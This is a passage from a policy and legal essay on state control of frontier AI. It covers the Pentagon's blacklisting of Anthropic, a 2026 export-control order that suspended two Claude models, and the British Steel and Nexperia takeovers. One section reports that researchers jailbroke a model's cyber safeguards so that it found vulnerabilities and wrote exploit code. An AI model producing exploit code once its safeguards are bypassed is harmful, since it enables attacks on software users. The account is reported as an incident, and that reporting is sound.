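Anthropic did much worse in Washington, where three judges refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during an active military conflict. The judges did agree to hear the case quickly.

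At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of its supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September they formed the majority that upheld it. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a risk the 2018 law covers, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. He took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

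Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. Lin applied a law about adversaries, while the 2018 law covers a risk from "any person", so under it the Pentagon had less need to show that Anthropic was hostile. But both cases involved the First and Fifth Amendments and nearly the same facts, and the courts reached opposite conclusions on retaliation. They also differed on urgency. The 2018 law normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond, but it lets an agency act first when national security urgently requires it, and the majority in Washington accepted that Hegseth could do so.

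On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no sign of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, similarly warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

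Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse wrote. The designation was still in force, so the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies and do ordinary business with defense contractors.

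### How far the courts deferred

Both courts accepted that they owed the Pentagon deference on national security, but Lin deferred on much less. She accepted that national security was a weighty interest and that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but she did not take its word that Anthropic was dangerous. She checked the officials' reasons against their own conduct and concluded that even "maximum deference" could not make up for the lack of any concrete reason to suspect sabotage. The majority in Washington left it to Hegseth to weigh the risks of a new technology and mainly asked whether he had stayed within the law.

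An AI company resisting a takeover could not count on a judge who would examine the evidence as closely as Lin did, because the government chooses which statute to use, and the statute sometimes determines the court. The section 4713 designation remained in force for nearly seven months before the D.C. Circuit ruled on it. If officials had taken a model's weights under a similar law, and the court had let the seizure stand for as long, they could have held the model until well after it had lost its lead.

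Courts would probably scrutinize a takeover more closely than the blacklisting. Governments have always had much more freedom to choose their suppliers than to take private property. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, even though the country was fighting the Korean War. The judges who refused to suspend the designation in April also stressed that Anthropic's losses were financial. Money would be less able to compensate the company for losing exclusive possession of its model weights.

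But the government would also claim that much more was at stake. It persuaded the D.C. Circuit not to interfere when the immediate issue was which chatbot the military could buy, and the same judges might be even less willing to suspend a seizure if told that a model was about to fall into Chinese hands. A company that drew a sympathetic judge could still win an order within weeks, as Anthropic did in California, but officials might have copied the weights by then.

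### A product both dangerous and essential

Lin took the government's continued interest in Anthropic as evidence that the government's security concerns were not genuine. She noted that the designation contradicted the DPA threat, and she pointed to what officials did afterward. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to deploy it.

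However, a product can be both essential and risky, since an unreliable supplier is more dangerous to a military that depends on its product. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes roughly this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a mission-critical model keeps control over the model's lawful military uses.

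Thayer's argument is a reasonable defense of refusing to buy Claude, but a less convincing one of what Michael wrote. On March 2 Michael described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security, and two days later he sent it draft contract language.

If the danger is that a supplier can influence a model the military needs, the Pentagon can remove the danger by giving up the model or by obtaining a copy that the supplier cannot influence. In 2026 it had other suppliers and could do without Claude. If only one company had a good enough model, the same reasoning would favor taking a copy.

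### What the government gained

The designation did not give the government any of the four kinds of control. Anthropic could still sell Claude to the public and kept its two limits, and the government obtained neither the weights nor a retrained model. Hegseth's demand for up to six more months of service came closest to commanding the use of Claude, but Amodei had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

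The government did punish Anthropic and stop buying its products, but it could have stopped buying them without a designation. The punishment also did some harm to the military. Hegseth had told Amodei at the February meeting that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

This case counts against the view that a government can get whatever control it wants. The Pentagon carried out its threat to exclude Anthropic and still did not have the product it had asked for. But the case is a limited test, because officials never tried to take Anthropic's model weights.

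### Whether exclusion made other companies comply

On another reading, the designation was meant to deter other AI developers and defense contractors from refusing the government. Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. If exclusion deters companies in this way, the government may have gained considerable control over Anthropic's competitors without compelling any of them.

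OpenAI's behavior fits this reading. It announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Amodei was describing a competitor, so his claim alone does not show that OpenAI gave up all meaningful limits.

But commercial interest could explain why rivals agreed, even without fear of exclusion. Any company that wanted the Pentagon's business had to accept "any lawful use", and several had done so before Hegseth threatened Anthropic. He told Amodei in February that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI signed after the threat, but it also had an obvious commercial opportunity because its main competitor had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

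The example may have more influence on companies that negotiate after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. They know that the Pentagon excluded a supplier after a dispute over contract terms and that the exclusion lasted through months of litigation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. But these companies also know that Anthropic survived after refusing the Pentagon's demands.

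The more companies comply in advance, the stronger the argument that governments would gain the power to command use of frontier AI anyway. Even without an emergency order or a security partnership, contract clauses can give the military broad permission to use a model. But a promise to allow any lawful use does not by itself oblige a developer to retrain a model that refuses certain tasks or to hand over its weights.

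Congress may also weaken the threat. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that by late July the following year's defense bill included language forbidding the Pentagon to designate a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. But if the final law changes only section 3252, the Pentagon could still use section 4713, the basis for the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

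## The June 2026 export-control order against two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, less than four months after Hegseth announced the blacklisting, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter using export controls to restrict who could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials had often applied export controls to the chips that run AI, but never to people's access to a model. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers that evening, and the public did not get Fable back until July 1.

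### How export controls work

Export controls forbid companies from sending certain things abroad without a government license for the particular transaction. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses most products that have both civilian and military uses. BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out its rules in the Export Administration Regulations. It normally publishes a list of controlled items and the countries for which each needs a license. An exporter checks the list and applies if necessary, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy help review the application.

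The regulations cover information as well as goods. An American company that emails a controlled chip design to an engineer in India has exported it. Showing the same design to an Indian engineer in California can also count as an export, called a deemed export, because the regulations treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners, but a researcher on a work visa does.

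BIS can also act without publishing a rule. It can privately send one company an is-informed letter, which immediately requires a license for a named export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it published a broader rule. Disobeying a letter is risky because a willful violation of the 2018 Act carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

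In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of some advanced AI models to the control list, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. When Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, it had no reason to think their users needed a license.

### Three days from release to shutdown

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order expressly stated that it did not create mandatory licensing, according to *License to model* (2026), an account of the episode by the law firm HSF Kramer.

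Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 is the public version, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Anthropic had tested those safeguards with the US government and others for thousands of hours before the release.

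Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow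 jailbreak.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times reprinted its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

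Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this could bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

The law firms HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane report that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic says only that the order took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

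### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and the two sides talked daily after that. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. The list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use the model. In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and he left the restrictions on Fable in place.

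He withdrew the whole order on the evening of June 30, 18 days after issuing it. The next day, Anthropic began restoring Fable to users around the world.

The main technical change in between was a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests to Fable and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic trained it to recognize the technique in Amazon's report and says it stops that technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the earlier safeguards did. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new ones extraordinarily strong.

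If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his first letter. But the public learned of CAISI's verdict from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in it. Lutnick wrote only that his office had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

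Anthropic also tested whether other models could produce the same results as the jailbreak. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also argued in an open letter to Lutnick that the threat was overstated.

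Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI policy, explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) why such evidence might not have persuaded officials. Officials could judge a model by what it adds to the abilities an adversary could already get elsewhere, and on that test Anthropic had a good case. Or they could ask only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks this second test is more defensible than its critics admit, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. That test would also let the government restrict almost any frontier model.

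The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported that officials worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A better classifier in Fable would not address that concern, but a government-approved list of partners would.

### Whether a model's reply is an export

The legal dispute is mostly about what Anthropic's users receive. When a foreign customer sends a request, the model processes it on computers Anthropic controls, and the customer receives a reply but never the weights. This is a deemed export only if Anthropic released technology to the customer, and BIS had long interpreted "release" narrowly.

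The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

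One of the government's two possible answers is that a foreign company can send a model a huge number of questions and use the replies to train a copy, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still exempts that version. The essay argues that a model's replies likewise should not count as exports just because they could be used for distillation.

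The government's other answer is that some of the replies are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for running a cyberweapon could fit that definition. Just Security had published a similar argument before the order, warning that frontier models can probably generate technical information that export rules already cover. This theory is more promising, but it justifies blocking only the dangerous replies. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that they helped people develop. To defend a complete ban on these grounds, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous replies from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

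The case for the order is much stronger for people with access to the model weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls, and the Harvard essay agrees that giving someone access to them probably counts as a release. Lutnick could therefore lawfully have stopped Anthropic from sending the weights abroad, and perhaps from letting foreign researchers work on them, even if he had no power over a customer in Toronto.

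### Whether Commerce met the law's conditions

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One of these, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's lawyers think that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that concern. But they found no precedent for using the provision to restrict everyone, whatever their country or purpose.

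A court might have upheld the order for Chinese and Russian users and struck it down for Canadians. The models might still have stayed unavailable, because Anthropic could not reliably tell a Russian user from a Canadian one.

The other provision, section 4817 of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Under the Act, several agencies take part in identifying these technologies, and the public can comment. Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. Some months before the order, Cremean (2026) argued in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that controls on AI under this test would have marginal benefits at best.

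In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, on what basis he could bypass it. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but that BIS does not necessarily consult them when it sends an is-informed letter. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed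 him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

Kessler's account of how BIS normally handles these letters does not settle what section 4817 requires. The Act does support him on one point, because it allows interim controls on emerging technologies and lists informing a person that a license is required as an example. Congress evidently expected BIS to send such letters. But the same sentence of the Act limits these controls to technologies the government has already identified through the interagency process. Unless Commerce can show that it had identified models like Fable and Mythos that way, section 4817 is a weak basis for the order, and the department would have to rely on the military-intelligence rule.

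### Why no court ruled

Anthropic would have had trouble getting a judge to decide any of this. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law governing federal agencies, normally requires an agency to ask for public comments on a new rule and lets courts strike down decisions that are unlawful or poorly reasoned. The export statute exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security from both provisions. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites this exemption as its reason for changing a different export rule without public comment. Judge Lin relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act when she struck down one of the Pentagon's designations in August, so the export statute removes one of the grounds on which Anthropic beat Hegseth.

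A company can still argue that officials plainly exceeded their powers, but courts rarely accept this. FedEx made this argument against BIS in *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022). The D.C. Circuit agreed that it could hear the claim but rejected it because BIS had not clearly gone beyond the statute. Anthropic's strongest argument would have been the one about access, since BIS's own published opinions contradicted the letter. The major questions doctrine might have helped a little.

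The exemption does not prevent constitutional claims either. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce was punishing it for its dispute with the Pentagon, as Lin had already found the Pentagon was doing. As evidence, it could have cited Hegseth's public celebration of the export order and reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. But Commerce, unlike Hegseth, had a specific report of a security problem from a company on good terms with Anthropic.

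Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers sued. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the order, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane note in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

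If Legion had continued its case, the court would probably have dismissed it as moot. The D.C. Circuit (2007) did so in an appeal over arms-export licenses, under a different statute, after the State Department agreed to resume processing an exporter's applications. The government can therefore impose a control, get what it wants and lift the control before a judge rules on the merits.

Suing would hardly have been faster for Anthropic than talking. Its quickest victory against the Pentagon, Lin's order of March 26, came 17 days after it filed suit. At the same speed, a case filed on the night of the shutdown would have produced a ruling on June 29, one day before Lutnick withdrew the export-control order.

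### The export rules since June

Commerce has not replaced the June letters with a general rule on who may use AI models. Its next major rule, in November 2026, concerned remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries. A company now needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

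BIS based the November rule on the shipment of the chips, so it did not have to claim that remote access is itself an export. That approach fits its older opinions better than Lutnick's letter does. The rule also formally removed the control-list category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Without that category, officials who wanted to restrict a frontier model quickly would probably send another is-informed letter, and the company receiving it could raise the same objections.

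### The strongest case for the argument

The June order is the best evidence so far that a government can control a frontier model without a security partnership. Lutnick's letter took two frontier models off the market in an evening, well within the 48 hours that Wasil and colleagues allow for halting a dangerous system. He needed no new statute, appropriation or declared emergency, and did not have to send anyone to Anthropic's offices.

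He did this on doubtful legal authority. Anthropic could have tested that authority by keeping the models running and waiting for prosecutors to prove their case, but its executives would have risked long prison terms. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $900 billion. The only sensible course was to obey first and argue afterward, and the order was no longer in effect by the time anyone had argued much against it. The Transformer article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

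Anthropic was perhaps an unusually cooperative target. Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay proposing that the government be able to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. The company protested that Lutnick's order was neither transparent nor fair, but it did not dispute that the state should have such a power. A developer that rejected that power might have gone to court the same night, but it would still have had to switch its models off while it waited for a judge to rule.

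The order also affected people whom no American statute protects. In *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the British academics Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. They conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw. The argument that a state could take control anyway is therefore false for most of the world's governments, because they cannot order an American company to do anything with its models in the United States, and Washington can cut them off.

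### What the order could not do

Lutnick could only stop access to the models, and even that power had gaps. His letter restricted access by foreigners. Americans lost Fable because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and a company with good identity checks could have kept serving them. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer. If it builds a working citizenship check, a second letter like the first would leave the model available to most of its American customers.

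The letter also did not prevent Anthropic's American employees from using the models inside the company or training their successors. In an emergency where a model was rapidly improving itself in the laboratory, an export ban would not have stopped the dangerous work.

The order did not give the government a right to use Fable or Mythos or a copy of their weights, and it did not require Anthropic to repair the safeguards. Anthropic could legally have left both models switched off permanently and sold its older ones. Export licensing lets the government block a transaction, but nothing in the 2018 Act requires a company to make a product for export.

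### Trading a ban for concessions

A government can still use a ban to get things it has no power to order. Anthropic wanted Fable back, so it built the new classifier, a small change to its product made largely to satisfy officials. Lutnick's withdrawal letter also lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look actively for security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

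Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. It will give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with the testers, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government research. This resembles a modest security partnership, and Anthropic entered it while one of its main products was under a government ban. But some of these concessions would have come without the ban. The company had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it says its promises partly reflect that work. The June executive order was also pushing developers toward such commitments.

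The government does not seem to have gotten what Hegseth demanded in February. None of the three commitments concerns autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and in October Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court. Spencer Fane notes that the full terms are not public, so Anthropic may have made a private concession. More likely, Lutnick had less leverage than the shutdown suggests. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and a long ban would have hurt the government too. Federal agencies were among the first organizations to get Mythos back, and Rozenshtein thought prolonging the order could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

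The order's effect on other companies may last longer. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of organizations whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for the limit, and no letter from BIS to OpenAI has become public. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step toward a wider one. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler said that developers who bypass the voluntary system now know that BIS can restrict their models.

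Officials have traded export permission for money as well as cooperation. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of certain chips to China in return for export licenses. The 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxing exports, but companies that got their licenses through such a deal have little reason to challenge it.

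A president might offer an AI company a license in exchange for a copy of its weights. The company could object that this would take its property without payment, and Supreme Court decisions support both sides. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) treated trade secrets as property but held that a pesticide maker had no claim over data it gave the government to get its product approved, if it knew beforehand how officials might use the data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to farmers whom the government required to hand over part of their raisin crop. It explained that permission to sell ordinary produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. An AI company would argue that its software is also an ordinary product, but the government, having already restricted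 the model as a danger to national security, would compare it to a pesticide.

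## Emergency takeovers of British Steel and Nexperia in 2025

In 2025, two European governments intervened in industrial firms much more directly than the United States did in Anthropic in 2026. None of the American actions put officials inside the company. In April 2025, Britain took over the running of British Steel. It had no legal power to act at first, but the steelworks and the people who ran it were in England. In September, a Dutch minister used a 1952 law to give himself a veto over the decisions of the chipmaker Nexperia, but most of the company's chips passed through a factory in southern China.

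### Britain's one-day statute

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, in eastern England, has Britain's last two working blast furnaces. Jingye, a Chinese industrial group, bought the company out of insolvency in 2020. In March 2025 Jingye said British Steel was losing £700,000 a day, turned down a £500 million government grant toward electric furnaces, and announced plans to close the blast furnaces. A blast furnace is costly and difficult to restart once it has cooled, so the works could not easily reopen if it ran out of raw materials.

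According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), the Department for Business and Trade had neither the legal power nor the budget to intervene at that point. On March 28 its officials advised ministers to let the company close the furnaces. Three days later they learned of canceled orders and diverted cargoes, which meant stocks would reach their minimum within days. The department offered to buy the raw materials itself, but talks with Jingye on April 9 and 10 ended without agreement.

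On Friday, April 11, the government announced that it would recall Parliament from its Easter break. Both houses passed the bill the next day, and it came into force at once, according to American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025). Jingye later complained, in a statement carried by AAP, that the whole process had taken six hours. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* reports that Parliament did not change the text, and objects that ministers can use the new powers without parliamentary scrutiny.

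Section 2 of the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* applies when a steelmaker's equipment in England is at risk of going out of use and the business secretary thinks it is in the public interest to keep it running. The secretary can then give the company and its directors binding instructions, such as to sign contracts, make payments or appoint officers. The instructions must serve the "continued and safe use" of the equipment.

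Section 3 lets the secretary take over if the company disobeys or might disobey. For the same purpose, he may do anything the company could do, and the law treats his acts as the company's own. He may enter the site by force, install managers and prevent the sale of equipment. Anyone who is on the premises or has dealings with the company must give whatever help he reasonably requires. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. People who obey are protected from lawsuits.

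Jonathan Reynolds, then business secretary, told Parliament that the powers should not last "any minute longer than is necessary", as Morningstar reported. Two Conservative peers wanted to limit the main power to one year, according to the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Marshalled List of Amendments*. The Act has no expiry date, and the government was still relying on it well into 2026.

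### The workers at the gates

On the morning of April 12, hours before the bill became law, steelworkers confronted Jingye executives trying to enter the works. LBC's *Race to save British Steel from permanent shutdown* reported that the police came. In *DBT*, his record of a Commons exchange ten days later, the member of Parliament Lewis (2025) said the workers believed the executives meant to shut down a furnace permanently. The industry minister, Sarah Jones, answered that the government was "not aware of any deliberate acts of sabotage".

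Officials and advisers from the accounting firm EY arrived that evening under the authority of the Act. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and cut off their access to the company's accounts. British Steel had an interim chief executive within two days, and a shipment of raw materials reached the nearby port the day after that. On April 22 the company announced that it had secured both furnaces, but three days later its stock of iron ore pellets was one day away from the minimum.

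The government now had close to operating control, but it exercised it through British Steel's own staff. About 3,700 permanent employees kept making steel, while the department's site team had only ten posts. By the end of January 2026 the secretary had issued 17 written instructions, on matters such as safety, staffing and funding. Output still fell short of the weekly plan almost every week, partly because the equipment was old. If the workforce had sided with Jingye, ministers could still have used their right to enter the site by force, but they could not have run it.

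The British Steel takeover supports Seth Herd's claim that governments readily write new laws in a crisis. It also shows that a legislature can move quickly against an owner's wishes, since Jingye opposed the takeover. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Jingye could not have won the company back with a lawsuit like the one that returned the American steel companies' mills in 1952. It could at most have asked a judge to overturn particular instructions on the grounds that they went beyond the Act.

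But the government had advantages that a president might lack. It had a large majority in the Commons, whereas Truman could not get a seizure law through the Senate, and its officials had considered emergency legislation as early as October 2024. Even so, the Act came 12 days after the news about the raw materials, which was soon enough to save a blast furnace but would be far too late in the AI emergency that Wasil and colleagues describe.

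Ministers also waited for the Act before entering the steelworks, although the furnaces were days from trouble. They evidently thought they needed legal authority, even in a crisis and with a friendly workforce.

### From control to ownership

Jingye kept all its shares for another 15 months but had no say in how British Steel was run. The government had spent £377 million on the company by the end of January 2026, including the cost of advisers. By June, it had provided about £555 million in working capital, according to Argus Media. The 2025 Act makes such spending a debt that British Steel owes the government, so Jingye's shares lost value on paper as the rescue went on.

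Taking ownership required a second law, which took about two months to pass rather than a day. Reynolds's successor, Kyle (2026), announced a nationalization bill that would also repeal the 2025 Act in *Letter from the Secretary of State*, sent to a parliamentary committee in May 2026. The government introduced the bill on May 14 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and it became law as the *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* on July 15. Ministers signed the *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026* the same day, and the state took ownership of British Steel on July 16.

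A junior minister, Blair McDougall, apologized to the Commons because the regulations had taken effect before Parliament saw them. He said the government had wanted to make the transfer outside working hours, for commercial and diplomatic reasons and to avoid disrupting the works, according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2026). The government now intends to modernize the company with private investors.

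McDougall also said that an independent valuer would decide how much Jingye was owed, and that the amount "could be nil". Jingye called the compensation on offer "virtually zero" and opened consultations under an investment treaty (Global Times, *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization*, 2026). It repeated its demand for compensation in August (Arnoldi, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*, 2026). A treaty claim could cost Britain a lot of money, but owners rarely get their property back through such claims.

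### The Dutch order against Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech, a Chinese technology company, owns Nexperia, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive in 2025. The Dutch government had signs that Zhang was moving assets and intellectual property to a foreign entity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs issued order against Nexperia over governance concerns*. The government feared that Europe would be unable to get the chips in an emergency.

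On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act. No minister had used it since it took effect in 1952, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for one year. Karremans could block or reverse company decisions that threatened Nexperia's future as a European business, but normal production could continue (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

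This power mainly let Karremans block Nexperia's actions. He did not send officials to run the company, as Reynolds had at Scunthorpe, or order it to deliver chips. A court, not Karremans, removed Zhang, in a case that Nexperia's own senior executives had brought.

The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run, suspended Zhang on October 1. The executives had accused him of a conflict of interest, saying he pushed Nexperia to order up to $200 million of silicon wafers from a Shanghai factory he controlled when it needed only $70 million to $80 million worth. On October 7 the judges confirmed the suspension, appointed a new director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer use its votes to choose who ran it.

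| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 30 | Karremans issues his order without announcing it |
| October 1 | The court suspends Zhang |
| October 4 | China restricts exports by Nexperia's Chinese operation |
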